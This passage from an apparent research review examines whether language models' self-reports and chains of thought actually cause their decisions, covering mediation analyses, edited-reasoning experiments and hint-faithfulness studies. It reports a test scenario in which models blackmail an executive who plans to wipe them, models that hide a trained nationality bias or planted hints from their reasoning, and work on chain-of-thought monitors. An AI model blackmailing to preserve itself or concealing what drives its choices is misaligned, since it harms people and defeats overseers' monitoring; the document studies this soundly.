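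Study 2a can't distinguish between these explanations because it varied the question. It shows that asking about emotion increases punishment, but not whether the question amplified a state, created one, or just changed what kind of text the model was continuing. An association between talking about anger and acting on it, merely inherited from the training data, would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't rule out such an association, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does.

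One finding favours their account. Asking o3-mini how it feels to see the split made its choices more sensitive to how unfair the split was, as one would expect if the question amplified a reaction to unfairness. But the question also draws attention to the split, which could produce the same effect.

The ranking of the models is harder to reconcile with their account. The order by indirect effect at average cost is o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5, and the order by the effect of asking is exactly the reverse. If both studies measured how much a model's emotion influences its choices, we would expect the orders to be similar. Four models are too few to conclude much, and the two effects are on different scales. Still, asking changed GPT-3.5's behaviour far more than any other model's, while the rating it gave hardly predicted what it did, so being asked seems to have mattered more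 than the rating. GPT-3.5 also reported strongly negative feelings even about fair splits.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, which could serve as a summary of the measurement reactivity explanation.

### The arithmetic control

Study 2b tested one form of reactivity, in which any task between the split and the choice would raise punishment. In it, 66 people solved sums such as 10 + 40 and clicked on the answers in the same kind of grid used for the emotion ratings. Doing the sums didn't noticeably change how often they punished, and people who rated their emotions punished somewhat more than people who did sums (a standardised difference of 0.19). The test for that difference has 1,418 degrees of freedom, but there were only 142 people, with ten rounds each. It seems to count every round as an independent observation, which would make the result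 look more certain than it is.

Liu and colleagues report this control only for people, though it would have been more useful for the models. Without the ratings, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 had to answer with only their choice. With the ratings, they wrote two numbers first, which gave them extra tokens and extra passes through the network before choosing. The two reasoning models wrote a chain of thought in both conditions, and asking for ratings affected them less. That might be a coincidence, but an arithmetic version for the models would have been an easy way to check. Martorell and Bianchi's question about reply length showed that neutral questions can have an effect too.

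Even a successful arithmetic control would rule out only the effect of answering a question in general, and would not show that the emotion question works by revealing an existing emotion. People in Study 2a also punished more after being asked about their feelings, and kept doing so in later rounds without the question. The researchers call this emotional carryover, but a lasting suggestion would produce the same pattern. A better comparison for the models might be a question about how fair the split was, or about a feeling with no obvious connection to punishment, such as nostalgia.

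### Where the variation in ratings comes from

The coefficient b depends on differences in ratings among rounds with the same split and cost. Differences between reruns of a single prompt would support a causal reading, but the main data contain no reruns because each persona saw each combination of split and cost only once.

The differences between agents came mostly from the personas. When Liu and colleagues ran the agents without persona text as a robustness check, the standard deviation across DeepSeek-R1 agents fell from 13.4 to 2.0 for average valence and from 0.11 to 0.02 for punishment rate. For o3-mini, the figures fell from 4.4 to 2.0 and from 0.18 to 0.03. Sampling mattered much less. DeepSeek-R1's agents differed as much as before when the researchers set its temperature to 0, which removed nearly all the randomness.

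The persona in the prompt can affect both the rating and the choice. The prompt described how sensitive the model's character was to injustice, gave the average score for comparison and explained what a high score meant. A model can use that information both to report anger in its rating and to decide to punish, without the rating affecting the decision. Sequential ignorability then fails because the persona is a common cause of the rating and the choice.

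The regression included a separate intercept for each agent, which should remove most of the persona's constant influence, given 50 rounds per agent. The intercepts don't remove differences in how personas respond to circumstances. Suppose one character gets much angrier as splits get greedier and also punishes greedy splits more readily, while another does neither. Ratings and choices would still move together within each agent.

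A second analysis shows how a rating can act as a proxy for the persona. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each choice from the split, the cost and the two ratings, and estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions. The classifier was not given the persona text, so the ratings were its only source of information about the persona. Valence contributed 43% for o3-mini, which the researchers took as evidence that the model weighed emotion heavily. But for agents without personas, valence contributed only 27%, and the contribution of cost rose from 27% to 44%.

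The personas also make it unclear whose anger the rating describes. The prompt told the model to forget that it was an AI and to be the person described. GPT-3.5 refused more than 90% of the prompts until a further message told it that it was a fictional participant in a hypothetical task. Treating the rating as a measurement therefore means assuming that the model represents its character's anger and that this representation drives the choice. Researchers could test this reasonable hypothesis with steering, but not with the ratings alone.

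### Emotional words in the chain of thought

Liu and colleagues also applied mediation analysis to DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought. They counted words related to unfairness and words with emotional associations. They found that reasoning with more unfairness words also contained more words with negative associations, and that these negative words predicted punishment. They regard this as further evidence that emotion came before the choice.

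The analysis of the chain of thought is weaker evidence than the analysis of the ratings, because the experimenters did not assign the treatment. They measured unfairness by counting words in the same text as the mediator, and a longer chain of thought may contain both more unfairness words and more emotion words. An emotion dictionary may also count words such as "unfair" or "punish" as negative, in which case the mediator overlaps with the treatment and the outcome.

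They also found that when DeepSeek-R1 had punished in one round, its reasoning in the next round contained more negative words, and it was more likely to punish again. They described this as an apparent escalation, in which the model seemed to get angrier the more it punished. But agents with harsh personas punish often and write angry reasoning in most rounds, while agents with lenient personas do neither. Pooling them would produce this pattern even if no agent ever escalated.

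The study gives good evidence that asking about feelings changes what these models do, but only weak evidence that the ratings measured a state that was already driving the choice, because the researchers had no independent measure of that state. They acknowledge something close to this when they recommend that future work look inside the models.

It is unclear how common this use of mediation analysis is. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier 100-agent study by three of them, in which reported emotion correlated with punishment. Other researchers have treated a model's confidence as a mediator of its decision to abstain from answering. Much of the work on models' self-ratings, including Kocielnik and colleagues' comparison of stated intentions with behaviour, reports only correlations.

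### Mediation where people show none

If shared prompts and learned associations can produce indirect effects, models should sometimes show mediation where people don't. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) provide a test of this in *Plausible but Not Valid*, although their purpose was to find out whether models can replace human survey respondents. They had 37 models answer a 68-item questionnaire on attitudes to change at work, engagement and job performance. The models answered as Lithuanian employees, using profiles of real people who had completed the questionnaire. The researchers selected seven possible mediation paths between scales that had no significant indirect effect in the human data. The models' pooled answers showed significant indirect effects on four of them.

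Their follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), tested 47 text-generating models separately, with 100 profiles each. A path counted as false if its confidence interval excluded zero and the standardised effect exceeded 0.10. The model gpt-5.4-mini produced the most, with six of the seven false paths. The median model produced two, and six models produced none. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents from the distributions and correlations in human data, also produced none.

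These counts need some caution because a path without a significant effect in 263 people may still have a small real effect, and the test doesn't measure whether the model's effect differs from the human one. With only 100 profiles, any single path could easily have come out significant or not. Still, six out of seven is hard to dismiss. None of these models had a job, so when gpt-5.4-mini's answers suggest that one workplace attitude affects another through a third, they don't reflect a process that happened in an employee.

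The false paths arise partly because the models' answers on different scales correlate too strongly. If three standardised scales all correlate with one another at r, then a = r and b = r/(1 + r), so the indirect effect is r²/(1 + r). This is 0.07 at r = 0.3, below the threshold for a false path, and 0.23 at r = 0.6. Attitudes to change and performance correlated at 0.37 in the human data and at 0.75 in gpt-5.4-mini's answers.

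The profiles help explain the inflated correlations. Changing an employee's position between managerial and non-managerial moved the text-generating models' scale scores by a median of 0.47 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. But the models' answers otherwise varied too little. The standard deviation of a typical item was about half the human value, and only 28% of the human value for gpt-5.4-mini. Because a change in position shifts several scales at once, and there is little other variation, the scales correlate too strongly.

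A text-generating model answered all 68 items in one piece of text, so each answer could have affected those after it. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 decision models, a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale and writes no text, so these models had no earlier answers to read. As a check, the researchers split one decision model's questions across three separate requests, and 98% of its rounded answers stayed the same. Twelve of the 14 decision models still produced at least one false path, and two of them produced six.

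The decision models' indirect effects can't have come from written ratings influencing the decisions, because no written rating was available. It is also implausible that the models had states of workplace engagement that raised their performance. The mediation analysis gave significant results even though the ratings were by-products of the profile and the questions.

### Indirect effects from the meaning of the questions

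The wording of the questions can produce such effects even when the feelings of managers and other employees don't differ between profiles. Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues have developed this idea since 2014 as the semantic theory of survey response. They used text-analysis algorithms to score how similar survey items were in meaning, and these scores predicted much of the pattern of correlations in people's answers to questionnaires about leadership and motivation. The algorithms did less well with a personality test. On this theory, many correlations between scales follow from what the items mean, so a researcher could predict them before anybody answers.

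The theory has an awkward consequence for mediation. Take three statements: "I welcome new ways of working", "I feel enthusiastic about my job" and "I take on extra tasks". Suppose that a respondent answers purely by keeping similar statements consistent, and that this produces correlations of 0.6 between the first and second statements, 0.6 between the second and third, and 0.36 between the first and third. Then a = 0.6, and:

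b = (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.36) / (1 − 0.36²​ᐟ²) = (0.6 − 0.216) / 0.64 = 0.6

The 0.36 in the denominator is the square of the correlation between the first two statements. The indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which equals the correlation between the first and third statements, so the direct effect is zero. A researcher would report that enthusiasm fully mediates the effect of openness to change on extra work, but this result arises only because the second statement lies between the other two in meaning.

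"Angry" arguably lies between "unfair" and "punish" in the same way. The fairness game differs from a questionnaire in that the experimenters assigned the splits and the outcome was a choice with a stated price. But a language model's choice is also text that has to fit the text before it. If the model has learned how unfairness, anger and punishment go together in human writing, its rating and its choice will both fit the split and each other. The regression would then give an indirect effect whether the rating was a cause of the choice or a by-product.

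A rating would be more convincing as a measurement if it agreed with evidence from outside the model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) made this comparison for whole models, without a mediation analysis. Models' self-ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings of their behaviour, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The human and model judges agreed with each other reasonably well (0.59), so the low figure isn't simply due to noise in people's ratings. Language models may share assumptions about how a responsive assistant describes itself and how it writes, which could explain the difference. If so, using a second language model to validate the first one's ratings could reproduce the problem described by the semantic theory.

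## Experiments that remove or edit the report

A model's written rating is text in its context window, so an experimenter can remove or replace it and see whether the decision changes. This tests whether the report affects the decision without assuming that ratings are as good as randomly assigned. Researchers have mostly done this with questionnaires, checklists and chains of thought rather than with ratings of emotion.

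### Removing the questionnaire

Kocielnik and colleagues removed the report by moving their questionnaire to a separate conversation, so the model acted without its answers in the conversation. The questions were about the task, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a card game about risk. They ran each model under 54 conditions, which varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and which of two opposite policies the questions described. The correlations below are across those conditions.

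| Task | Report and behaviour, one conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the first three tasks averaged 0.40, which is in the range psychologists find for people's intentions and actions. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that a model gave more stereotyped answers in conditions where it stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. The drop for the card game was too small to distinguish from chance.

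The last column is the most useful for our question. For implicit bias, almost exactly the same conditions produced more bias with the questionnaire in the context as without it, so the questionnaire can't explain much of the difference between conditions. It could still have raised bias by the same amount in every condition, which a correlation wouldn't detect. For sycophancy, behaviour with the questionnaire didn't, on average, predict behaviour without it, and for one model, Qwen 235B, the correlation was −0.96. Priming would explain why the behaviour changed, but it's less clear why the pattern across conditions would reverse.

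Context priming is close to what we have called report as cause, except that the questions may do some of the priming. Common-cause coupling fits either of the other two readings, because the shared cause might be a state that the report describes or something else that shapes both report and behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the couplings that survived separation, those for honesty and implicit bias, to the models' training. But they calculated the correlations within each model, and a model's training is the same in all 54 conditions, so training can't produce them by itself. Something that differed between conditions must have affected both the report and the behaviour. The system prompt is an obvious candidate, since both conversations started with the same one.

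The correlations behind these averages also varied widely between models. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Claude's fell from 0.75 to 0.65, while LLaMA's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas made their reports more consistent between conversations but did little to strengthen the correlation with behaviour. In separate conversations, the correlation rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell to 0.38 for honesty.

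### Editing a checklist

A more precise test keeps the questions in the context and changes only the answers. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this on tasks where a fixed rule turns the model's intermediate text into its final answer, so every edit has exactly one correct final answer. The study tested 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, with sampling and any built-in reasoning mode switched off.

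In one of their examples, Qwen-3 8B graded a student's explanation of why each further electron is harder to remove from silicon. The model marked seven of the eight statements on a checklist as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the mark for one of those seven, that the student had correctly related potential energy to ionisation energy, to false. They placed the edited checklist at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue from the words "Final grade". The question and the student's explanation stayed in the prompt. The model wrote 6, as the rule requires.

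Let m be the model's own checklist, m* the edited one, y and y* the grades the model gives after each, and C the rule that turns a checklist into a grade. Somov and colleagues counted how often C(m) = y, how often C(m*) = y*, and how often both were true of the same case. They call the drop from the first share to the last the faithfulness gap. Averaged over the 12 models, with the gaps rounded separately, the results were:

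| Task | Answer fits own text | Answer fits edited text | Both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry with a checklist | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Judging a claim from yes-or-no questions | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Checking a statement against a table | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Predicting a program's output from a trace | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

They conclude that the intermediate text influences the answer but is not a stable cause of it. The gap is weak evidence for this, because it can't be negative and simple mistakes increase it. Suppose a model always graded from the checklist but added up the marks correctly only 63% of the time, with independent errors before and after the edit. Its gap would be 0.63 − 0.63² = 0.23, which is larger than the real models' gap of 0.18 on chemistry.

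Comparing the first two columns is more informative. The edit hardly lowered the fit between checklist and grade in chemistry, but lowered it considerably on the program task. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own trace in 74% of cases and the edited trace in only 17%. Another of the paper's examples suggests why. A short function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, and the model has to say what it returns for 3. The correct trace contains y = 4, and the answer is 8. If the researchers change the trace to y = 7, the model has to answer 14 to count as faithful. But the code is still in the prompt and still returns 8, so a model that can work out the result from the code gets the right answer by disregarding the trace.

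The models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues treat this as an asymmetry in how models use the text, but they made corrections only where the model's own text had been wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

In a further experiment, the model copied its checklist into a call to an external program, which then computed the grade. Across eight models, the gap fell below 0.03 in most cases, though two small models still had gaps of 0.26 and 0.18 on chemistry. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, except on the program task, where they think capable models had bypassed the trace. The experiment doesn't clearly separate these explanations, because the external program doesn't miscount and has no access to the student's answer, so it would close the gap whichever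 of the two had caused it. It does show that handing the decision to something that receives only the report reliably makes the report a cause of the decision.

Instructions helped less. Telling Qwen-3 8B to treat the edited text as the ultimate truth raised the share of chemistry cases that passed both checks from 0.52 to 0.63, but on a task that involved judging claims, the share fell from 0.31 to 0.21. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the chemistry share to 0.73 but did not raise the claim-judging share, which was 0.29. So whether a report affects the decision depends partly on training, and a result for one model may not apply to its successor.

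No such rule links ratings of anger or risk to decisions. Six true marks give a grade of 6, but a risk rating of 2 doesn't imply any particular decision, so an experimenter who edits the rating can only measure whether approvals become more or less frequent.

### Cutting and corrupting chains of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard tests for a chain of thought in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. After the model had reasoned about a question, usually in three to six sentences, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. If the model gave the same answer after one sentence as after all of them, the later sentences had probably not affected the answer.

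They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One question said that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what percentage of the whole population owns at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures and chosen 7.2%. A second model then changed 24% to 20% in one sentence of that reasoning, and the first model continued from there. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

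The results varied widely between tasks. On algebra problems, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer in about 44% of cases, averaged over the cut points, and inserting a mistake changed it in about 52%. On easy science questions, the figures were 2% and 7%. The model may have relied less on its reasoning for the science questions because it could answer 96% of them correctly without it, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. The chemistry and fact-checking tasks in *Breaking the Chain* fit this pattern. Without any intermediate text, the models judged 82% of the claims correctly, but only 27% of their chemistry grades were right. Their answers also followed edits to the text less reliably in fact-checking, where the fit between text and answer fell from 0.70 to 0.55, than in chemistry, where it fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

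A report can also affect a decision that the model could make without it. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet cutting or corrupting it changed more answers than on any other task except algebra. Sycophancy is another example, because a model can decide whether to go along with a group without answering a questionnaire. In such cases the text may influence the decision because it could easily go either way. If a rating affects choices in the fairness game, it probably does so in this second way, since the prompt contains everything the model needs to choose.

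Models also differ on the same task. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's account of an event and that person's written interpretation of it, then replaced the interpretation with an observer's. Ratings by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 of how the person saw the event moved in the expected direction on most dimensions, while those of EmoLLaMa, an older model trained on emotion data, hardly moved. The models were rating somebody else's reactions, so the experiment shows only that some models use written interpretations much more than others.

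Lanham and colleagues ran two more tests to find out which property of the reasoning mattered. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots of similar length did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the benefit did not come from the extra tokens alone. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model probably wasn't relying on information hidden in the choice of words.

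Later researchers have refined these tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of cutting the reasoning before step i by the drop in the log-probability of the answer:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

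Here q is the question, a is the answer, and r₁ to rₙ are the steps. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with the full reasoning and 0.3 without the later steps, the score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. The score can detect an influence too small to change the answer.

These tests measure only part of faithfulness, because an answer can depend heavily on text that gives the wrong reasons for it.

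### Swapping reasoning between prompts

For a 2025 post, *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to recommend approving or rejecting loans. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American. The model wrote its reasoning before each recommendation. After training, it followed the rule in 99.5% of new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. With otherwise identical applications, it called a deficit of $1,090 a minor concern when the applicant was Canadian and a sign of financial strain when the applicant was American.

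They then took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. This is the crossed condition that mediation analysis normally has to estimate. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the old reasoning rather than the new nationality. The report was a cause of the decision, even though the reasons in it were not the ones that distinguished approvals from rejections.

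When the researchers let the model add to the old reasoning before answering, 75% of the recommendations stayed the same. When they deleted the second half and let the model write its own, only 37% did.

The model could also apply the rule without writing out any reasoning. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, another 2025 post, reports a test in which Arditi made the same model give its recommendation immediately. It followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases with the original instructions and in 81.3% with instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. Half of the applicants were Canadian, so approval rates for Canadians and Americans differed by about 47 and 63 percentage points, respectively. With the old reasoning in place, changing the nationality reversed only about 15% of recommendations.

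So the direct effect of nationality was much larger when the model had no reasoning to read. No single percentage describes how much of the effect passes through the text, because the direct route and the route through the text can substitute for each other. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* takes the results as evidence that the reasoning is left over from training and that the model doesn't need it. This is mostly right, but the swap shows that the reasoning still influences the answer when it is present, even if the model could do without it.

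A commenter on the original post suggested that the model decides before it starts to reason, writes excuses for the decision, and then takes its answer from those excuses because this is easier than going back to one word in the prompt. The commenter expected longer or more varied training to remove this behavior. On this account, the report results from an early decision and is a cause of the final one. Another commenter pointed out that the reasoning often ends with a phrase such as "likely to repay the loan on time". If the reasoning, which is the mediator, already contains the outcome, freezing the reasoning will preserve the outcome. The same would be true if the mediator were a model's rating of how inclined it was to punish someone.

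Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, moved reasoning in the opposite direction, from a question with a planted hint to the same question without it. They took chains of thought that the hint had influenced but that didn't mention it, and inserted increasingly long portions after the unhinted question. The more of the reasoning they inserted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the model reaches its answer through real but biased reasoning rather than justifying an answer it has already settled on. But they selected chains that ended in the hinted answer, and any chain leading to an answer tends to push the model towards it. A comparison with chains that reached the same answer without the hint would have shown how much the hint added.

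Asking a model afterwards is an unreliable way to find out whether inserted reasoning affected its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, inserted reasoning that changed models' answers and then asked the models to explain the change. For the most extreme insertions, more than 90% of the explanations didn't disclose the influence.

### Resampling instead of rewriting

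An edit may have no effect because it doesn't fit the text around it. Macar and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive plans to wipe the model and that he is having an affair, and the model sometimes blackmails him. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's chain of thought that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or mentioning consequences. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning on other runs. They also had the model generate many possible sentences at the exact point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

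Sentences from the first three sources had little effect on how often the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences generated on the spot had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether. The model often ignored the sentences from the first three sources or soon contradicted them. In the blackmail scenario, 24–28% of them produced no visible change in the text that followed, compared with 11% of the sentences generated on the spot.

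*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models detect such changes with only very modest accuracy, and do about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own. This is some evidence that the model doesn't notice the tampering, but an edit can fail without being detected. If everything else in the context points towards blackmail, one sentence of doubt may be too little to change the decision, and reasoning models have learned to correct sentences that don't fit. The sentences generated on the spot may also contain more than the intended doubt. One might refer to the executive by name and propose another plan, and the plan could account for much of the effect.

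Generating replacements from the same point has the same statistical advantage as rerunning a single prompt, since only the sampler determines which sentence comes next. *Thought Anchors* (2025) introduced a method of this kind to find the sentences that guide the rest of a chain of thought. However, it can't be used to study a sentence or rating that the model never writes at that point.

Macar and colleagues also ran an ordinary mediation analysis. They gave Qwen3-8B identical résumés with names that suggested either a Black woman or a White man, and asked whether to offer an interview. The mediators were 16 groups of similar sentences that might appear in the model's reasoning. Using regression, they attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which of these sentences appeared, and the mediation was significant for five of the eight résumés.

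They then estimated the effect of each kind of sentence by resampling, as the change in the probability of an interview from just before the sentence to just after it. These estimates can differ greatly from those of a regression. Chains of thought that contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, so a regression would treat the sentence as an excellent mediator. But writing it had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. In the resampled estimates, the kinds of sentence that appeared more often for one group tended to shift the decision in the direction of the known bias, but the correlation was only 0.25.

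### A stated motive that made no difference

In the blackmail scenario, the models sometimes wrote that their own survival took precedence over ethical considerations. Readers might naturally take this as the motive. To test it, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models and resampled from each sentence 100 times. A model may express a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea was absent from the whole chain. They then compared the outcomes:

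importance = D[ p(outcome | idea absent) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. For statements about self-preservation, it was between about 0.001 and 0.003. If the only possible outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, each with a probability near 50%, this would correspond to a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds of resampling. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten exposure, had larger effects, but such a sentence already comes close to stating the decision.

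This is good evidence that writing about survival didn't cause the blackmail. Macar and colleagues also suggest that the statements are rationalisations, and that self-preservation may not matter much to the behaviour. They acknowledge that they examined only text and could have missed a difference between what a model writes and what it represents internally. They still think the result is suggestive, because a model facing a complex situation often has to write down its goals to act on them.

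That argument is stronger for long calculations than for a motive. Resampling removed the statement about survival, but the emails about the wipe stayed in the context in every run. If those emails put the model into a state that favours its own survival, that state could have affected the plan whether or not the model mentioned it. If the idea disappears from the text so easily, its absence from a chain of thought is weak evidence that the state was absent too.

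Likewise, a written rating may accurately reflect whatever led to the decision even if replacing the rating doesn't change the decision. To test whether the threat of being wiped matters, an experimenter would have to remove the threat from the emails without editing the model's sentences.

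## Testing stated reasons by changing the prompt

If an experimenter removes the threat from the emails and the model stops blackmailing, the threat affected its decision, whatever it wrote about its motives. To test a stated reason the same way, the experimenter changes a possible cause in the prompt, sees whether the decision changes, and checks whether the model named that cause.

### Planting a hint

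Most experiments of this kind plant a hint in a multiple-choice question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models on 498 questions from two standard tests. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. Young counted the hint as influential if the answer switched to the hinted option. For those cases only, Claude Sonnet 4 read the chain of thought and judged whether it relied on the hint.

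Five of the six kinds of hint added text to the question, which gives 5 × 498 × 12 = 29,880 runs. The answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of them, or 34%. Claude judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 7,161 of those cases, so the rate is:

7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%

In the other 3,115 cases, the hint apparently changed the answer, but the model didn't say so.

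This calculation leaves out the runs in which the answer didn't switch. A hint might raise the probability of an option from 10% to 40% without the model choosing that option. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many models often didn't mention the cue in those cases either. These omissions are hard to interpret, because if the cue had no effect, the model had no influence to report.

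Some switches would also have happened without the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions, but asking again without the hint would have produced that answer on 5 of them. If the model acknowledges the hint 15 times, the usual calculation gives an acknowledgment rate of 15/30 = 50%. Only about 25 switches were due to the hint, so 15/25 = 60% is a better estimate. Even at a temperature of 0, which Young used, an irrelevant extra sentence can change a model's answer.

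The choice of judge matters more. Young also searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes" and had three other models judge the unclear cases. This gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% for that hint when Claude was the judge. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The phrase search counted any mention, even if the model wrote that a professor favours B and then argued for B entirely from the subject matter.

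### How often reasoning models name the hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts, they biased prompts by placing the answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers followed these cues, but their chains of thought didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to extend the test to reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

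Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. The figures probably differ because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model was possibly a later version. Such a large gap makes it hard to treat either figure as a property of the model. Across the 12 models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer before to 79.4% when the answer had supposedly been obtained through unauthorised access.

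Which text counts as the report also matters. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though they may just be giving short answers. Either way, a researcher who sees only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

Models mention less obvious cues less often. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested models that take images as well as text, with questions such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. When a cue changed an answer, they classified the reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or left it out. Models mentioned cues in the text more often than visual cues, such as a thicker box around one object. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement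 learning also mentioned a cue more often when it pointed to the wrong answer than to the right one.

Sometimes a reader could tell from the reasoning that something was wrong, even though it didn't mention the cue. For example, one model described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

Agents add a complication, because much of what influences them comes from tools rather than from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The context revealed the user's politics or another preference, either in a plain summary or in raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. This context appeared in either the user's message or a tool result. They looked for a stated decision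 to tailor the answer, since a model can mention that a user is conservative without saying that this shaped its reply. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models stated such a decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer it.

Weaker cues may explain part of this pattern. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. Answers matched the cue 58% of the time for summaries in the user's message and 43% for raw material from a tool. If the cue caused fewer of the matches with raw material, the models had less tailoring to report. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

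Even when a model does name the hint, the sentence that names it may not affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step changed the expected result in Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. Without a hint, at least one step usually made a lasting difference of 0.1 or more. With a hint, usually no step did, and even the steps that mentioned the hint fell short of this threshold. The hint had probably settled the answer already, so a sentence could correctly name the hint as a cause without itself affecting the answer.

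### Hints that take work to use

The main reply to these results is that most of the hints were too easy. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes between reasoning that justifies a settled answer and reasoning that the model needs to reach one. A model can act on a professor's opinion without writing anything about it. But if the hint is a calculation whose result points to an option, and the model can't do the calculation in a single pass, it has to write out the working to use the hint, and a reader can see it.

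METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises similar evidence from the organisation's own tests. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the text that the model had used it.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated Emmons and colleagues' experiment on 11 models, using questions that each model could usually answer by itself. It measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, the difference fell to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed the harder hints too, but almost always said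 that it had.

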